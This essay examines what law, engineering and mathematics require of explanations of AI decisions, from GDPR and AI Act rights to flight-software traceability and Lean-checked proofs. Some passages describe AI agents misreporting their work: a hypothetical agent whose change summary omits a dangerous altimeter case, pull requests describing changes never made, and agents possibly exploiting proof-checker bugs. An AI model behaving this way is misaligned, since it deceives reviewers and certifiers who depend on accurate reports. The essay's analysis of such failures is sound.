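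For ten cases, one legal expert chose the passages that supported the court's finding. A second expert, who did not see the rest of the case, then judged whether the human and machine selections supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one. The passages chosen by MaRC failed both tests in seven of the ten cases, and those chosen by ISR failed both in nine. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", or parts of dates. The human expert had chosen whole paragraphs that told the story in order, and the second expert found these far more adequate.

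Only one expert judged the ten cases, so the exact counts don't mean much. Part of the problem also comes from the methods, which can cut a sentence off just before the important word. Still, the result is the reverse of the citation audit's, where models gave reasons that a lawyer would accept but that often made no difference to the verdict. MaRC's passages did seem to matter to the prediction, but a lawyer would reject them as reasons. If the model did use those passages, tidier highlighting would only hide the problem. A developer should want to see the fragments even though a judge couldn't put them in a judgment.

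Namazov and colleagues also found that earlier researchers had trained models on mislabelled cases. In the training portion of one widely used collection, 3,549 cases were labelled "no violation", but the label was correct for only 652. Most of the others were inadmissible, meaning the court had turned them away without deciding whether anyone's rights had been violated. A lawyer would not confuse the two outcomes, and no explanation of a single prediction would have revealed the mistake.

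Replacing the expert with language models did not work well either. Three models judged the same passages, and the best agreed only moderately with the expert, with wide uncertainty around that estimate, so a firm that wants to know whether an explanation would satisfy a lawyer still has to ask a lawyer.

### What EU law promises the person affected

A person affected by a decision usually can't test the system behind it or hire an expert. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people certain rights when a decision about them is fully automated, including a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025.

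A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. She asked how the check worked. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that a company might tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

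The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. A company can't satisfy them with a sensible account of why lenders generally refuse people like CK if its own system relied on something else. It also can't refuse to explain simply by claiming a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

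This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, which leaves a large gap. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include a credit score that a lender relies on heavily. But the right doesn't normally apply if an official really considers the case and could decide differently.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" system from a list that includes many uses in credit, hiring, education, public benefits and the courts. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision". The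 right applies even when a human makes the decision. But the supplier can sometimes classify a listed system as not high-risk, and ordinary contract review isn't on the list.

Under the text adopted in 2024, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but people may not yet be able to make much use of it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for those on the list. The delay would cover the definition of a high-risk system, though not Article 86 itself. If the definition is not yet in force, an organisation could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to.

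The Act also requires explanations for other people. Suppliers must document how a high-risk system works before they sell it (Article 11), and must give the organisations using it enough information to interpret and oversee it (Articles 13 and 14). *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* matches explanation methods to these duties. One result is that explaining one person's refusal, as Article 86 requires, needs a method that can explain single cases, while the general documentation for Article 11 needs one that describes the system's overall behaviour.

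Its rankings are less reliable. SHAP comes first overall for all three duties, but the scores are the researchers' own ratings, which they revised from ChatGPT's first draft. They gave SHAP full marks for identifying the inputs that matter, though Létoffé and colleagues' two-input example shows that it can get these wrong. The Act doesn't name any method, and the researchers warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance.

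### Getting a different result or showing that the decision was wrong

Telling people what would have changed the result, as the Court of Justice suggested, can help them do better next time, which researchers call "recourse". Someone seeking recourse accepts that the refusal was right and wants to qualify in future. Contestability is the ability of an affected person to find and use grounds for overturning a decision they think is wrong.

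Even recourse is harder to provide than it seems, because a true reason may not be the only one, as with the contract that had two faults. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family who apply for public housing in the United States. They have more than $100,000 in assets and own a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualifies them. A language model's explanation mentioned only the assets.

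Arunkumar collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models, using seven sets of rules for public benefits and computer access. In six of the seven, when a request failed for several reasons, correcting just one almost never changed the result. The models' explanations covered enough of the reasons to make approval possible in 23–99% of such cases, and the leading commercial models achieved 92–99%. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal generally helped the weaker models. Checking whether the stated reasons were true was useless for finding the bad explanations, because nearly all the reasons were. A strong language model could find them when asked to judge whether following the explanation would get the request approved.

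Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the standard methods help even less with contesting a decision. Suppose a bank's system refuses an applicant a loan, and the explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances. This odd result suggests that the system makes mistakes about people like her. But almost every system makes some mistakes, so the bank can admit this one and still maintain that it was right to refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for counterfactuals and for rules that state which facts were enough for the decision.

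They propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a bank to reverse a decision by its own standards.

**Equally good models disagree.** Developers could usually have trained many other models that are just as accurate overall, and these may give different answers about the same person. Suppose that 60 out of 100 such models refuse the applicant and 40 accept her. Whichever answer her data really supports, at least 40 of the models get it wrong. In general,

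chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of the two shares

If the bank has no reason to prefer its own model, it has to accept at least a 40% chance that its decision was wrong. If 99 of the 100 models refuse her, that minimum chance is 1%, and she has little basis for challenging the decision.

**The data about her is wrong.** The bank may have recorded an old job, counted a debt twice, or confused her with someone of the same name. If she proves the error and the system accepts her with the correct data, the bank can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model. She therefore needs to see the data the system used and to rerun it with corrected entries.

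**The system left out evidence.** A program that detects cheating might flag a student's essay from the text alone. The student may have dated drafts and handwritten notes that show how she wrote it. Even if the program judged the text correctly, a decision should take account of all the available evidence, and the drafts and notes suggest that she didn't cheat.

Lawyers know how to appeal on the grounds of wrong data or missing evidence. Disagreement between models is a newer ground and harder to argue. It shows that the result was partly luck, but not that the applicant should have got the loan, and a bank could reply that most of the models also refused her. Still, a 60–40 split between models gives the bank good reason to send the case to a person.

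Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to much of this, since it requires accurate data and lets people express their point of view about a fully automated decision. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling supports their argument about data, because an explanation of how a company used someone's data should reveal what that data was. It gives less support to a right to learn how other models would have decided. Training extra models costs money, and letting people query a system may expose how it works. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that an organisation that can't support a challenge to a decision perhaps shouldn't automate it.

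Their case against standard explanations has an important exception, which they partly acknowledge by setting ethical grounds aside. An explanation of what changed the result is weak evidence of a factual mistake, but it can be good evidence of an improper reason. If changing only an applicant's sex turns a refusal into an acceptance, that counterfactual is strong evidence of discrimination, and the law may require a new decision even if the prediction was accurate. Similarly, the supplier's name in the contract example would be evidence of an improper reason if the company had promised to judge every bid on its terms.

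But the person has to be able to ask about the right change. Software that looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision may report that the applicant needs another £2,000 of income and never mention her sex. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, also doubt that ordinary counterfactuals are enough to overturn decisions, and propose letting people test a limited number of changes of their own. That would help someone who already suspects a problem, but it leaves the person with the least time and expertise to find the error, so advice services or regulators would need access too.

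### When an explanation discourages an appeal

When people can follow a court's reasoning, they also tend to accept its decision more readily and are less inclined to challenge it, even if the decision goes against them. For AI-assisted rulings, greater trust and fewer appeals could be a benefit or a danger.

When a ruling is right, a good explanation can spare the losing party the cost and worry of a hopeless appeal and leave the court more time for other cases. If the ruling is wrong, a convincing explanation may stop the only person who would have exposed the mistake from appealing. This danger is greater when the AI also writes the reasons, because language models can write convincing explanations for wrong answers.

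Suppose 100 people lose their cases and 20 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, 50 people appeal, including 10 of the 20 with good grounds. With explanations, 30 appeal. If those 30 include 15 of the people with good grounds, the explanations have helped people recognise mistakes, but if they include only 5, the explanations have hidden mistakes. Appeals fall from 50 to 30 in both cases, and people might report the same increase in trust.

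A court that introduces AI explanations should therefore not treat fewer appeals as a success in itself. It could have independent judges review random samples of unappealed rulings from before and after the change and compare the error rates.

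## What engineering requires of an explanation

Engineering regulators want to see the reasoning before anyone flies the aircraft or drives the truck, whereas courts mostly correct a bad ruling after it has harmed someone. Engineers have to show that a product meets each of its requirements and explain why they chose its design over the alternatives. If the product fails, they also have to find out what went wrong.

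### Traceability, design rationale and the safety case

Traceability is a recorded link from each requirement to the design, work and test that meet it. In airliner software the links run both ways, so a reviewer can start from a requirement and find the code and tests for it, or start from a line of code and find the requirement behind it. Tracing back from the code reveals any code that has no requirement and so does something nobody asked for.

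A design rationale explains why engineers met a requirement in one way and not another, which these links don't show. It records the options they considered, the reasons for their choice and the assumptions that choice depends on.

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight in June 1996, partly because such an assumption had become hidden. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4. One step converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format too small for it, and the error shut the guidance computer down. Engineers had left three of seven such conversions unprotected to save computing time, reasoning that those values could never grow large enough to cause an error. That was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster. The inquiry board found no justification for the decision in the source code, and concluded that the volume of other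 documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Engineers break the main claim into smaller ones until test results or calculations can support each one. For an automatic truck brake, they might argue separately that it detects cyclists, that it stops the truck in time, and that it rarely brakes unnecessarily.

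A safety case can also be plausible and wrong. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. A language model asked to write a safety case for a finished design could also start by assuming the design is safe, like the agent that settled on its legal advice before opening the contract.

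### One change to flight software

Suppose an airliner's software must warn the crew when the plane is below 800 feet with its landing gear still up and its engines near idle. Crews complain of false alarms, which occur because the altimeter sometimes reads low for a moment. An engineer asks an AI agent to fix this, and the agent makes the software wait until the conditions have lasted two seconds before warning the crew.

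The agent can justify the two-second delay. The longest false reading on record lasted 1.4 seconds, and an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet a minute loses only 50 feet in two seconds. A reviewer can check both figures without knowing how the agent arrived at them.

But the agent also had to decide what happens when the altimeter gives no valid reading, and it chose to restart the two-second count. If a failing altimeter drops out every second and a half, the count never reaches two seconds and the crew gets no warning. The agent's summary, "adds a two-second delay to prevent false alarms", is true but leaves this out. The tests pass because none of them includes an altimeter that repeatedly drops out.

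Traceability gives the reviewer a chance to notice that no requirement covers invalid readings, because the line that restarts the count should have no link. However, the agent might link that line to the requirement for the delay, and the link would look plausible. The agent should have asked the engineer what the warning should do when the altimeter fails, but HiL-Bench showed that agents often fill such gaps without asking.

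The table lists what the record of this change should contain.

| Reader | What they must decide | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Whether to accept the change | The engineer's instruction; the requirement, linked to the changed lines and tests; the behaviour before and after, including with invalid readings; the options rejected; the agent's assumptions; any tests it changed or couldn't run |
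| Certifier | Whether the aircraft is still safe | The updated safety assessment; results from independent testers; other functions that use the same altimeter; who approved the change; which version of the agent made it, and whether anyone relied on its work unchecked |
| Accident investigator | Why the warning didn't sound | The software version on the aircraft; the altimeter readings, the count and the warning signal, all with times; what the crew saw and did; everything the reviewer and certifier had |

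The count is easy to leave out of the record. If the flight recorder stores only the altitude and the warning signal, investigators will see only that the aircraft was low and no warning sounded. They could work out the count from the altimeter readings, but only if the recorder sampled them often enough to catch brief dropouts.

A justification is mostly enough for the reviewer. It is often enough for the certifier too, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In a September conference paper, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs in safety-related work without that check, they should have the tool approved to a standard that matches the risk.

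The investigator has more use for a faithful explanation. If the agent copied the restart from another program, where it was harmless, the agent may have copied it elsewhere too, so the investigator needs to know where the restart came from. A log of the files the agent opened would be better evidence than the agent's answer a year later.

Legal scholars and computer scientists have reached similar conclusions about storing explanations. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) point out that people may need to keep explanations for later examination. If an explanation is ambiguous, as a set of heatmaps can be, they may also need to record how the reader interpreted it. For the landing-gear change, that would mean storing the reviewer's reasons for accepting it alongside the agent's reasons for making it.

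A team can also specify in advance how an agent should work. *Collaborative Agent Reasoning Engineering (CARE)*, a NASA memorandum by Ramachandran, Jha and Ramasubramanian (2026), describes a process in which experts and developers first write down the agent's tools, sources and expected output, then its policy for reasoning and handling uncertainty. The team writes the agent's instructions only after people have approved that policy. In a trial on searching for Earth science data, an agent built this way ranked the right dataset first for 71.7% of 621 artificial queries, compared with 69.1% for another agent with the same model and tools. On 43 harder queries from experts, it found 27.2% of the relevant datasets in its top five results, compared with 20.2% for the other agent.

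Those gains are modest, and the trial didn't test whether anyone understood the agent better. The approved policy would still help a reviewer. If the policy required the agent to ask before deciding how to treat invalid sensor data, the reviewer could search the log to see whether it had asked.

### Whether reviewers understand what they approve

Most evidence about agent-written code comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share projects. To propose a change, a developer submits a "pull request" containing the new code and a description, and a maintainer of the project merges or rejects it. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers had made with the agent Claude Code. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of similar requests written by people. More than half of the merged agent requests were merged without further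 changes.

A merge shows that someone accepted the code, but not that they understood it. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong et al., 2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents and found serious mismatches in 406 (1.7%). The most common mismatch was a description of changes the agent hadn't made. Projects accepted 28.3% of the mismatched requests and 80.0% of the others.

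That gap suggests that reviewers catch many false descriptions, although mismatched requests may also have had worse code. The accepted 28.3% are more worrying, because the project's history now contains a false account of what changed. The researchers inspected only 974 requests by hand, so the true share of mismatches could be higher. Omissions are also harder to find than mismatches. For example, what the description of the landing-gear change says matches the code, but the description is incomplete.

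*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested understanding directly, though in people writing code rather than reviewing it. In the experiment, 52 developers completed tasks with a programming library that was new to them, half with an AI assistant and half without. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group averaged 67%. Developers who had the assistant write code and then asked it to explain that code tended to score higher than those who only delegated. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the explanations may not have caused the difference.

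These studies involve agents that are now old and projects where mistakes usually do little harm. Aviation reviewers follow stricter procedures, but they too can approve a change without understanding it. A company could check a reviewer's understanding by asking them to predict how the software will behave in a situation that the description doesn't mention. For example, a reviewer who can't say what the landing-gear warning does when the altimeter stops giving readings isn't ready to approve the change.

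### Aviation's two kinds of explanation

Learned models that run on an aircraft raise a different problem, because they contain no lines of code that engineers could link to requirements. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA set out what it expects from companies seeking approval for such models. The paper defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results, at the right level of detail and at the right time.

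EASA divides explanations by reader. Developers, certifiers, maintenance staff and accident investigators need detail about the system's inner workings. They want to connect its inputs with its outputs, find bias and errors, and know where it stops working well. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other operators need information that helps them do their current task.

For the first group, the system must report how confident it is and detect inputs outside the conditions it was built for. It must also support recording, so that the airline can check that crews are using the system safely, the manufacturer can watch for gradual changes in its behaviour, and investigators can reconstruct accidents. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself. For accidents, the recording must show the order of inputs and outputs and any breakdown in communication between the system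 and the crew, which may require recording voices or images. On an aircraft, the memory must survive a crash and keep its contents for long periods without power. EASA intends the accident record for official safety investigations, which aim to prevent future accidents and don't assign blame, so it serves a different purpose from the reasons in a judgment.

For operators, the usefulness of an explanation depends largely on when it comes. If a system can lower the landing gear, EASA wants it to tell the crew beforehand, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, an explanation may not be useful until afterwards. Pilots can also use their training to work out some of the reasons themselves, which EASA calls "latent explainability".

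The operator's needs also depend on how much authority the system has.

| Level | What the AI does | Example | What the operator needs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Presents information | Highlights nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond existing display rules |
| 1B | Helps with decisions | Suggests a diversion | Enough to judge the suggestion |
| 2A | Does set tasks under supervision (cooperation) | Prepares the aircraft for landing | What it decided and did |
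| 2B | Shares a goal and adjusts the plan with a person (collaboration) | Acts as a virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate the plan |
| 3A | Acts alone, but a person can override it | Flies several drones under one operator | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B | Acts with no operator | Flies fully autonomously | Nothing, because there is no operator |

Even at level 3B, EASA expects developers, certifiers and investigators to need explanations.

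Two parts of the guidance are weak. EASA requires companies to ensure the "validity" of explanations, but it covers this in one sentence and gives no advice on how to comply, though it does for timing and detail. The section on operators would do little to help a company notice that a clear, prompt explanation could misstate what the system did. EASA also suggests, perhaps rightly, that operators who trust a system may accept less detail. But people who trust a system are also less likely to look for its mistakes, so trust is a poor reason to give them less to check.

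None of this is binding yet. In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by publishing its first proposed AI rules, which would set general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA's replies were still pending in September. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft update of its concept paper that covers level 3 and systems that learn by trial and error, with comments due by 12 August.

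For other industries, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, in 2025. When it was still a draft in 2024, Fresz and colleagues hoped that such standards would clarify how transparent the AI Act requires a system to be. The specification gives guidance on which approaches suit different people's objectives during a system's life, but a certifier would still have to decide how faithful an explanation must be.

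### Writing the requirement at Daimler Truck

Engineers also struggle to write such requirements for their own products. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, asked eight practitioners at Daimler Truck to specify explanations for Active Side Guard Assist, a safety feature that detects people and cyclists beside a truck. The participants thought aloud as they identified what needed explaining, wrote requirements and checked them. At each stage, different people tried three standard techniques, such as interviews, diagrams and walkthroughs.

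None of the techniques worked well. Participants disagreed about what an explanation was, and in brainstorming sessions they drifted towards familiar subjects such as performance. They then wrote untestable requirements that overlapped with fairness or accountability. By the final stage, they often discussed the wording instead of whether an explanation would help a driver. Those who checked the requirements against the law couldn't interpret its terms and had no lawyer to ask.

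The results are preliminary, and without a comparison with ordinary requirements, it is hard to tell how much of the trouble was specific to explanations. The participants were engineers and researchers, and some of their disagreement may have arisen because no drivers took part.

The requirement "The driver should understand why the truck braked" is too vague to test. A testable version might be: "Within one second of automatic braking, the display shows which side the hazard is on. In a trial, 18 of 20 drivers can name the side. When testers delete the hazard from the sensor data, the truck doesn't brake." The deletion test checks whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that the hazard it points to really caused the braking. Drivers can't judge this for themselves.

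Obaidi and colleagues turned a guideline listing ten properties of good explanation requirements into a drafting tool that uses a language model. Six requirements engineers worked 23.5% faster with it, but developers rated the results neither clearly better nor clearly worse than handwritten requirements.

### Testing in place of explanation

Many engineers would object that a system needs no explanation if they have tested it thoroughly, given it a backup and confined it to conditions it can handle. This is the reliability objection again, and it is better supported in engineering than in law because engineers can often run the same test thousands of times.

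Suppose an airport uses a camera system to find debris on its runways. Staff can put out bolts and scraps of rubber in rain, sun and darkness, and count how many the system misses. If it finds enough of them, the airport has little need to know how the system recognises a bolt.

Statistics show how far this can go. If a system fails at a constant rate r per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than r, testers need that chance to be 5% or less, which requires

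T ≥ 3 ÷ r, approximately

| Failure rate to rule out | Hours of testing without a failure | Time for one system running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

The last row is roughly the standard for failures that could destroy a large airliner. A thousand systems running nonstop would need 342 years to demonstrate it, and a change to the software could mean starting over. Simulators are faster, but they contain only the situations somebody thought to include. Before Ariane 5 launched, for example, nobody simulated its actual flight path with the guidance software in the loop.

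Backups help with this, but much less when a single fault can disable both the main system and the backup. If two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred affects both computers, both will fail about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Ariane 5's backup guidance computer ran the same software as the main one and failed in the same way a fraction of a second before it.

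Having separate teams write versions of the same program protects against failure less than one might expect. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written independently from one specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Two copies of one AI model would probably make even more of the same mistakes. Engineers therefore need to know why each version works before they can treat one as a backup for the other.

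Strict operating limits are the best substitute for explaining a learned model. A simple conventional program can supervise the model, for example by capping an aircraft's taxiing speed and stopping the aircraft if the camera image looks unlike anything in the training data. Engineers can explain this program, and they then have to explain much less of the model. This works if there is a safe state to fall back on. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but one about to land can't, so somebody has to show that the pilots would have time to take over.

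EASA accepts part of the objection. In its concept paper, it recognises that engineers may not always be able to open the "black box", and allows other measures to deal with the remaining risk. It also treats evidence of good performance as a precondition for useful explanations. But for systems that learn from labelled examples, the most common kind of machine learning, EASA will at first refuse those in the two categories where a failure could do the most harm. For systems that learn without labels, it will accept only those where a failure would have minor effects.

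Testing helps least with a new design, whose dangerous conditions nobody has yet identified, and after a rare accident. If one aircraft lands with its gear up and no warning sounds, the airline has to decide whether to ground the rest of its fleet. Millions of safe flights don't show whether the fault is in that aircraft's altimeter or in software that every aircraft runs.

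## What science and mathematics require of an explanation

An airline looks for the cause of an accident to prevent the next one. Scientists often want to know why something happens even when nothing has gone wrong and nobody has a decision to make. An account of how an AI system reached a result may not help them much, because they want to understand the result itself.

A scientist may want grounds for believing a result, a method that others can repeat, or an understanding of why the result holds, and can have some of these without the others. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from an 18-year cycle in their records. The records gave them good grounds for their predictions, and anyone who could count could repeat the method, but they didn't know that a lunar eclipse is the Moon passing through the Earth's shadow. Conversely, astronomers today may understand exactly why a theory requires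 an unseen planet beyond Neptune but have little reason to believe the planet exists until someone finds it.

### When AI only suggests what to test

Duede's *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out that nobody can say which algorithm a trained neural network follows, because the network developed it during training. Duede, a philosopher of science, nevertheless argues that this opacity need not harm science. Philosophers separate discovery, in which someone thinks of a hypothesis, from justification, in which scientists find reasons to believe it. If a network only helps with discovery, and scientists then test the hypothesis by other means, nobody has to trust the network.

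One of Duede's examples comes from the study of knots. In 2021, mathematicians working with the AI company DeepMind wondered whether a knot's geometry was related to its signature, a whole number calculated by algebra. They trained a network to predict signatures from geometric measurements. It did much better than chance, so there was probably a connection. Feature attribution picked out the three measurements that mattered most. The mathematicians used these to write a formula, found knots that didn't fit it, and then proved a corrected version. Their proof doesn't depend on the network, so an unfaithful attribution would have wasted some of their time but wouldn't have led them to believe something false.

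This seems right when tests are cheap, as they were here. A chemist with a thousand suggested drugs and the money to test ten has more use for the system's reasons. If the system ranked a compound highly because it resembles a known antibiotic, and the chemist wants a new kind, the chemist can cross it off. The test also has to be independent. A pattern that a network found in patient records gets little support from those same records, so somebody has to look for it in new ones.

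### When the output is the evidence

Scientists also use AI to produce their data, in which case there may be no later test. Suppose a biologist tests whether a drug harms cells by having a network count the abnormal ones. The drug does nothing, and 1% of both the treated and the untreated cells are abnormal. The network finds 90% of the abnormal cells in each group. It also wrongly flags 5% of the healthy treated cells but only 3% of the healthy untreated ones, because the laboratory photographed the two groups on different days, in different light.

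| | Treated cells | Untreated cells |
|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Abnormal cells, correctly flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Healthy cells, wrongly flagged | 495 | 297 |
| Total flagged | 585 | 387 |

The drug appears to raise the number of abnormal cells by half. The network is about 95% accurate or better in both groups, so its accuracy would give no one reason to suspect a problem. The biologist could discover the problem by having a person recount a random sample from each group. A faithful explanation would also show that the network responds to the brightness of the background, so the biologist would know what to fix. Duede's defence of opaque models doesn't apply here, because the network's counts are the only reason to believe the conclusion.

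An AI-written proof is both the system's output and the evidence for its result, but people can check it without knowing anything about the system. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that mathematicians can gain knowledge from an opaque network if they add a program that checks its proofs by the rules people use, even when a proof is too long for anyone to check by hand.

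### Computer proofs before AI

Mathematicians were arguing about unreadable proofs long before neural networks could produce them. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases, too many for a person to work through by hand in a reasonable time, and used a computer to check them. Some mathematicians worried about mistakes in the program. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005 that dealt with that worry but didn't give a short reason why four colours suffice.

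In a 1994 essay, the mathematician William Thurston attributed the unease about the four-colour theorem mainly to people's desire to understand the proof, rather than to doubt that the theorem was true. He held that a mathematician's job is to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of it. He had learned this partly from his work in the 1970s on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. After he proved a series of theorems about them, other mathematicians soon left the subject. They had his theorems but not the way of thinking behind them, and students heard that he was leaving little in the field for others to prove. In his later work, he put more effort into explaining the background.

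### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, and had no accompanying paper.

By the next day, other people had checked it. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's users certified the proof on four points:

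1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two separate programs compared the two.
4. Every step follows. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

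The first point is easy to overlook. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, shows how a formal statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and for any power n above 2, it rules out

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

If someone writes this statement in Lean using its "natural numbers", which include zero, the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement but reject every attempt to prove it. A mistake that made the statement trivially true would be worse, because the statement would then be easy to prove.

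People therefore still have to read the statement, which can be a lot of work. The startup Axiom recently announced an AI-written formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic components of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and the Xena post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. The best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong list of groups would probably have made the theorem false.

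The fourth point depends on the checking programs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became good at finding bugs in such programs during 2026, and some people feared that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. Breitner had also just written a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and this checker was among those that accepted Alpöge's proof.

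Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat all this. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* includes the scripts for a check that covered all 175,187 files and found that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker verified the full proof in under half an hour. But when Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at an earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author ran out of memory and wouldn't vouch for anything until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores.

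### What people wanted after the check

The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certificate by saying they looked forward to work that would help explain the proof's new ideas. Alpöge also wanted the ideas explained. He had released the proof before mastering all the mathematics in it, and he intended to write a proper account once he had.

The first steps were to shorten the proof. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge admitted that a written version ran to 60,000 pages, not the 250,000 he had jokingly announced, and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. They also posted a "readable" edition four times as long, since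 people need some of the intermediate steps that a computer can do without.

Rubinstein has been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. The guide isn't yet a proof, but mathematicians can follow it, which they can't do with the complete proof. This makes it more useful to someone who wants to learn the method.

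In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede make a more fundamental complaint. They argue that mathematicians have always valued proof because it gives reasons that don't rest on anyone's word. In principle, a reader can work through a proof without help and see that it works. This requires the proof to be intelligible and shareable, and formal proofs needn't be either. The argument is consistent with Duede's earlier defence of opaque models, which concerned a system that pointed people to a result they could follow, whereas here people can't follow the result itself.

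"Empty" is too strong, because many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis or a generalised form of it. For example, Gary Miller's 1976 method for testing whether a number is prime is fast, but it was guaranteed to be correct only if the generalised hypothesis held. Alpöge's proof covers the form that Miller needed, so programmers can now rely on that guarantee without reading any Lean. De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing about what is missing. A mathematician who hopes to adapt the proof to another problem has to know which ideas make it work, and checking the proof will not reveal them, however often it succeeds.

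### A proof that people have worked through

Mathematicians got both a computer check and an explanation for another result that month. In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had proved the conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers.

The conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, concerns formulas that take a string of bits and give a number between 0 and 1. It states that if the output varies enough across inputs, and the formula isn't too complicated, some single bit must have a noticeable influence on the output. A quantum algorithm's chance of answering "yes" is a formula of this kind. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer could imitate the algorithm by reading the most influential bit, working out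 what remains of the formula, and repeating this until the unread bits hardly matter. So for yes-or-no questions on most inputs, a quantum computer couldn't get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one.

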